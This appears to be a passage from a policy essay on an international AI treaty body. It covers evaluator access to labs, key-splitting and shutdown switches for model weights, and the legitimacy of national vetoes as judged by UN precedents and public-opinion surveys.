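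OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI and can read safety case documents and test at least one internal-only model. They may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both judged that the pilot fell short. An international board would need the results that Transluce may not publish, so the treaty would have to give its inspectors a right to report them.

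A company would find it harder to share evidence with governments than with its own committee. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If China could veto an American company's request, the Chinese delegate would represent a country where some of those other developers are based. A full safety case might reveal training methods, weaknesses in the model and how the company protects its weights. But a delegate who couldn't see these details would have a defensible reason to vote no.

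The body's own inspectors could read everything and give the board only their conclusions. Delegates would then all depend on the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. Or each veto holder could nominate a few inspectors to work on the company's premises and take away only a written opinion. That would give a rival government some independent judgment, but would also put people it had chosen inside the laboratory.

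Technology could reduce what either side has to reveal. The UN's scientific advisers describe "confidential computing", a feature of recent chips. A company supplies its model, an inspector supplies a secret set of tests, and the chip runs code that both have reviewed. Each learns the results but nothing else about the other's material. The advisers warn that some states could probably break this protection, which is a serious limitation when the other party is a state. They also suggest that rival countries build and guard neutral data centres together.

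### Shared keys and shutdown switches

A company that loses a vote still has the model on its computers. Under the encryption plan in MacAskill's note for Forethought, the company could not run the model until six of the nine founders agreed to decrypt the weights.

Methods for dividing a decryption key among several members are well established. In a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the constant term of a polynomial, and each member receives one point on the polynomial's curve. A polynomial of degree five has six coefficients, so any six points reveal the key, while five points are compatible with every possible key. Under a two-thirds rule among nine founders, each member could vote yes by handing over its point.

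A key can also be split to enforce vetoes. Suppose a board of 12 requires nine votes, including those of the United States and China. The key could be the sum of three numbers, with the United States holding one and China another. The other ten members would share the third so that any seven of them could recover it. If either veto holder withheld its number, the others could not decrypt the weights. The same would happen if it lost its number, so the treaty would need a secure way to replace lost parts.

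Encryption controls only whether the company can start using the model. Once the members have unlocked the weights, anyone with full access can copy them, and the key can't limit what the model is used for, how many copies run or for how long. Encryption also doesn't help if the company kept a copy from the training run, when it had the weights in usable form. Special hardware might keep the weights encrypted throughout and require a new approval every month. Expert estimates collected by the UN's scientific advisers suggest how uncertain this is. For hardware that rival states could use to verify each other's AI work, they range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to produce it at scale to it being impossible.

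Shutdown switches like those in MacAskill's plan could stop a model after the members had unlocked it. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres disconnected from outside networks so that nobody can steal the weights, which rules out remote shutdown. In her national project, the President would send the order to a designated person on site. An international body could station inspectors from several countries in each data centre and authorise them to cut the power. This would not need a network connection, but the host government would have to let the inspectors stay.

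The number of countries needed to shut down a data centre also matters. As an example with invented figures, suppose nine founders act independently, and each has a 2% chance each year of using its switch without good reason and a 60% chance of using it in a real emergency.

| Founders needed to shut down | Chance of an unjustified shutdown each year | Chance of a shutdown in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
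| 1 | 17% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 97.5% |
| 6 | Less than 0.001% | 48% |

Requiring three founders to agree to a shutdown prevents nearly all the unjustified ones and keeps most of the protection. If shutdown required a two-thirds vote, as decryption does, the model would keep running in about half of all emergencies. But allies might act together, which would make unjustified shutdowns more common than in the table.

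A switch can't undo work the model has already finished, or stop a copy that someone has moved to another data centre. The host government can also disconnect the switch, since it controls the building and the roads to it. If the other founders tested their switches regularly, they would at least find out about the disconnection and could cut off the host's supply of chips before it had built much more.

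## Can a body with national vetoes be legitimate?

The governments that held the votes, keys and shutdown switches would make decisions for billions of people in countries that had none of them. Whether such a body could be legitimate depends partly on what "legitimate" means. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it meets moral principles such as justice and democracy, and in the sociological sense if people believe that it uses its authority appropriately. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg draw this distinction in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019) and study sociological legitimacy. They point out that people's belief in an organisation's legitimacy helps it obtain resources, make decisions and get members to comply.

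### Five standards

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. The first four standards in the table concern how a board decides, and the last concerns the results of its decisions.

| Standard | Requirement | High quota | Veto for named states |
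|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of states | Governments agree to the rules that bind them | More governments must agree to each decision, but they can still outvote the rest | Only veto holders know that a decision needs their consent |
| Equality of states | Every country counts the same | Met if each country has one vote | Not met |
| Representation of people | Decisions reflect the views of the people they affect | Partly met, since nine small countries can outvote three large ones | Met at most for people in the veto states |
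| Fair procedure | The same rules apply to everyone, and nobody judges their own case | Mostly met, though opponents of a change have an advantage | Not met if a country can block a penalty against itself |
| Good results | The body prevents disasters and people share the benefits | Stops more mistakes than a simple majority but rejects more safe systems | May bring in countries without which the treaty would fail |

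If a board of 12 needs a three-quarters majority to approve a larger training run, any four members can block it, whether they are rich or poor countries, while a veto protects only the country that holds it. But a supermajority rule is only as fair as the board's membership, because a country without a seat can't join a blocking minority.

Consent is also a matter of degree. A government that signs to avoid losing all AI-related trade, the penalty in MacAskill's plan, has consented, but not very freely.

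Weaker states usually get some protection in return for joining. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that powerful founders write veto and exit rights into treaties to win weaker states' support. *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024), the study behind this argument, found that the two rights are substitutes, so a treaty with one has less need of the other. An AI treaty that gave vetoes only to the strongest states would leave the others with only the right to withdraw. That is poor protection, because a dangerous system trained in California could still harm people in Nairobi after Kenya withdrew.

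### Objections from countries without a veto

Most countries would bear some of the risk with little say. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a UN agency's figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs at all, and 118 take no part in the existing international initiatives on AI governance. Camelli and de Mooij expect rules made by a small club of countries to reflect the power of its members instead of democratic legitimacy.

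People in those countries can still be harmed by decisions made elsewhere. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes attacks on Gulf data centres in June 2026 that disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states with no role in the conflict. The cause was a war, not a failure of AI safety, but the harm crossed borders in the way people fear harm from dangerous AI would.

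A veto can also outlast the power that justified it. In 1945 some governments warned that naming the permanent members too rigidly might stop the UN from adapting as power shifted. Amending the UN Charter takes two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, so each of the five can block an amendment that would remove its veto. If an AI treaty copied this rule, the countries that had the most compute in 2026 could still hold vetoes in 2076.

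Since 2022, governments have made similar complaints in the UN General Assembly about the Security Council veto. According to Security Council Report, Argentina called the veto "a privilege undermining the principle of sovereign equality among States", New Zealand called it "undemocratic and anachronistic", and Mexico called it "harmful and paralysing". Argentina's objection applies to any body that gives a few states a veto. Russia has defended the veto as a right that should push Council members to compromise.

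Vetoes don't protect countries without a veto from a deal between the countries that have one. Under MIRI's November draft, the United States and China could agree to raise the compute threshold tenfold, and no other government could stop them.

High quotas and vetoes also let a few governments withhold benefits from everyone else. For example, a country with a veto could block a new diagnostic system for Kenyan hospitals while its own hospitals use one that its companies trained before the treaty. Stauffacher, who heads a Geneva foundation, thinks most nations will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

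These complaints need different solutions. More blocking power would help Kenya stop a dangerous training run, but it would make the diagnostic system harder for the board to approve. A voting rule can't guarantee both safety and access, so countries without advanced AI would need a separate promise of access. Stauffacher compares this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on nuclear weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Many people in poorer countries think the nuclear powers did not fully keep that promise. Stauffacher therefore wants funding for shared regional computing centres and open models to begin early.

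### Reasons to accept an unequal start

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the great powers told critics of the veto that there would be no UN without it. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, said the critics could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. Supporters of an AI veto can make the same argument. If the United States and China stayed out, a board whose members all had equal power would control very little of the world's frontier AI.

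MacAskill makes a similar argument for starting with nine countries. In his note for Forethought, he admits that this group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He is unhappy about this but thinks starting with such a group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. He accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate but considers it less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate.

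This reply is plausible as a prediction about American politics, but it may concede too much. MacAskill wants a design ready in case some event suddenly makes governments willing to build AGI together. An event that could persuade the United States to share control with eight allies might also persuade it to share some with India or Brazil. A shortage of willing partners at the start also doesn't justify keeping the same arrangement thirty years later.

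The body would also need less legitimacy if its powers were narrow. Stauffacher would apply binding rules only to extreme risks that cross borders, and only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show frontier capabilities. Governments would keep full control over matters such as data, content and industrial policy. Few countries have developers who train models of that size, so most would give up little freedom. MIRI's drafts call for supervision of training from 10²² FLOP, which would affect universities and companies in many more countries and give those countries a stronger claim to a vote.

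Good results can make up for some procedural unfairness. People might accept an unequal board if it prevented a catastrophe, but they may never know that it had. Nobody can identify the people who survived because a training run did not take place, though it is possible to identify patients who might have been helped by a medical system the board rejected. The board would probably have to earn support through more visible results, such as sharing useful systems and publishing the dangers its inspectors find.

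### Do voting rules affect public support?

*Towards a More Nuanced Understanding* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2017) tested this in February 2016 with about 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Participants read about a climate conference of 190 countries. The researchers randomly varied whether the conference decided by consensus or by majority, and whether its decisions took effect automatically or only after the national legislature approved them.

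These rules did not significantly affect whether people thought the conference played an important role in society or should continue to make decisions. Anderson and colleagues compared the weakest version (consensus and national approval) with the strongest (majority voting and automatic effect). They estimated how much the probability of fully agreeing that the conference was important differed between the two. The 95% confidence interval ran from 13 percentage points in favour of the stronger version to 5 in favour of the weaker one in the United States, and from 3 in favour of the stronger to 15 in favour of the weaker in Germany. The study therefore gives no sign of a large backlash against majority voting, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

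Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the result, since most participants answered questions about the rules correctly. Participants who were more interested in international politics even considered the conference more legitimate when it had more authority.

Dellmuth and colleagues tested a wider range of qualities in late 2016, with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some participants read one positive statement about the UN or the IMF before rating their confidence in that organization from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a statement.

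| Quality in the statement | Average increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Promotes democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.425 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.383 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.368 |
| Gives countries an equal say | 0.256 |

An equal say had the smallest effect, about half that of promoting democracy. It was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the results for security, climate and the economy. But people tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good, so telling them that a few countries hold vetoes might have a larger effect than the one measured here. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations that give major states a special say are seen as less legitimate.

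The most direct evidence on vetoes comes from *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera. They asked people to choose between versions of the UN that differed in nine ways, including who held a veto. The survey covered 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019, according to their Good Authority summary, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*. On average, people did not favour abolishing vetoes, but they did favour giving them to other major countries. They strongly disliked the idea that UN decisions should bind only the countries that accept them.

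Opinions varied with what people's own countries stood to lose. In Democracy Without Borders' *International survey*, Chinese, Russian and American participants tended to want their governments to keep their vetoes, while people in Argentina, India and Spain were significantly less supportive. Vetoes on an AI board could divide opinion in the same way. Extending the veto to more major countries would be popular in both groups, but it would make deadlock more likely.

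Two other studies suggest that the public is less worried about international authority than many scholars are. *Reforming supranational institutions* (De Vries, Hix and Sorace, 2025) found support in 16 EU countries for more majority voting and stronger legal enforcement, regardless of the policies that came with them. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024) surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries and found that most did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. Neither study covered a board that could stop a country's companies from training AI, and opinion might change once a board did so.

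Delegates to international organisations rated legitimacy higher in regional organisations, in those that gave access to groups other than governments, and in those where diplomats deliberated, according to Forethought's summary of the 2022 survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein. The summary doesn't link any voting rule to legitimacy. An AI board might therefore gain more acceptance by hearing from scientists, companies and citizens' groups than by raising its quota from two-thirds to three-quarters.

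### Giving other countries a larger say

A double majority helps only the countries in the second count. MacAskill's count of founders protects eight American allies but not India or Kenya. The second count could instead include every country in the treaty. If 193 countries joined and an increase in the compute threshold also needed two-thirds of them, or 129 votes, any 65 countries could block it. Barbados would then have a vote on each increase. But a second count can't overcome a veto, so it would protect poorer countries from a dangerous approval but not from an unjustified refusal.

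Elected regional seats give smaller countries votes on the board. Under the two-thirds rule in MIRI's September draft, the council's ten elected members could together approve an exemption without the support of any permanent member. If the council instead required three-quarters of its votes, or 12, any four elected members could block an exemption.

The elected members of the UN Security Council have sometimes acted as a group. In March 2024 they made their first joint statement to the General Assembly, after the United States vetoed their draft calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. When Russia vetoed a draft on aid to Syria that all ten elected members had supported, Ecuador argued that the veto violated the will of the wider membership that had elected them, but the draft still failed. Elected seats also give each country little time on the Council. If ten seats with two-year terms rotated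 evenly among the 188 UN members without permanent seats, each country would serve two years in every 38.

Votes based on population would represent people more directly, but MacAskill's plan does little of this. Of the 10% of equity he reserves for countries that follow the rules, half goes to countries in equal shares and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive:

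5% ÷ 193 + 18% × 5% ≈ 0.9%

That is just below the 1% of investment a country needs for a board seat. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would hold 52%. Relative to population, its voting power would be more than 200 times India's. The reserved equity is more useful for sharing profits, and it partly answers the complaint that poor countries would miss the benefits.

A much larger population share would change the balance but might not represent people well, because governments would still cast the votes, including governments that nobody elected. Ghassim and colleagues found that survey participants preferred a second UN chamber of directly elected representatives to one of national parliamentarians, and preferred either to the current system. An elected chamber could start with the power to question the AI board and demand a second vote. Fair elections would be hard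 to organise in every country, so such a chamber is probably a long way off.

### Limiting the use of vetoes

The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) introduced a modest form of accountability. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto in the Security Council, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. The vetoing state gets priority on the speakers' list. It doesn't have to explain itself, although Security Council Report notes that every such state had chosen to speak.

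The UN General Assembly held its 21st debate on the use of the veto in April 2026, after the vetoes on the Strait of Hormuz (Baerbock, 2026). These debates have made governments defend their vetoes in public, but there is little sign that they deter vetoes. In March 2025 Philémon Yang, then the Assembly's president, noted that vetoes had become more frequent since 2022, according to the United Nations. But relations between the great powers also worsened in those years, so vetoes might have risen even more without the debates.

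A stricter rule would require a country to justify its veto with reasons that other countries could reasonably accept. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) defends such a test for countries divided between ethnic communities. In Northern Ireland, 30 members of the Assembly could sign a petition requiring a proposal to win support from both communities. Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Some concerned the Irish language or flags, but 19 concerned welfare reform and five concerned same-sex marriage, which were harder to present as vital interests of one community.

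Since 2020, a petition in Northern Ireland has had to state its grounds, and a 14-day period of consideration follows. Nobody had used the new procedure by the time the article appeared, so it is unclear whether the requirement works. The article suggests that an equality or human rights commission might judge the grounds better than a court. On an AI board, a panel of independent scientists could decide whether a veto had a genuine safety reason, and a veto without one would count as an ordinary no vote. This would prevent the most blatant abuses, but a government that wants a veto because it trusts nobody else's judgment would be unlikely to accept such a panel.

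Belgium uses a delay instead. If one of the two main language groups in its parliament believes a proposal threatens the group's vital interests, it can suspend the proposal for 30 days while the government looks for a solution. The groups have rarely done so. An AI treaty could give countries a similar right to delay a lower compute threshold. This would allow time to negotiate without letting one country keep the old threshold indefinitely.

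Another option is to stop countries from voting on their own cases. The UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Members followed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. Members have very rarely complied since 1960, and Russia has vetoed draft resolutions on its war in Ukraine. Governments disagree about what counts as a "dispute" and who is a party to it, and the rule doesn't cover enforcement measures such as sanctions.

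An AI treaty could avoid these problems by listing the decisions on which a country must abstain, such as whether to inspect a site on its territory or penalize it for breaking the treaty. An independent legal officer could apply the list. This would not work for decisions about whether to allow a system to be trained or deployed. The United States would have an interest in approving an American company's request, and China might have an interest in refusing it. If both had to abstain, they would lose the vetoes that had persuaded them to join.

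### A review date for the veto

Governments find it hard to remove a veto once the treaty is in force. By early 2026, 107 countries supported a French and Mexican proposal that permanent members of the UN Security Council voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. France was the only permanent member among them, and it had not cast a veto since 1989. Countries that want to limit vetoes in an AI body should therefore try to include the limit in the original treaty, while the future veto holders still need their signatures.

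MacAskill calls his treaty an interim arrangement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Intelsat, his model, gives some reason to hope that a national veto can be temporary. Its interim rules required American support for important decisions, but the later agreements required only two-thirds of the votes. By then the members had a working organisation, and the United States had reason to keep it going.

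Five years after AGI may be too late for a similar bargain. A country that controlled the most capable systems by then might no longer need its partners' money, chips or consent. An earlier review, for example five years after the treaty took effect, would give those partners more influence.

MacAskill's draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old rules continue, a veto holder can keep its veto by refusing to agree to anything else. If the veto disappears, its holder may leave the treaty before the deadline. As a compromise, each veto could become a right to block a decision with the support of one other member. On a board of 12 with a three-quarters quota, China would then need one ally to stop a proposal, while a country that had never held a veto would still need three.
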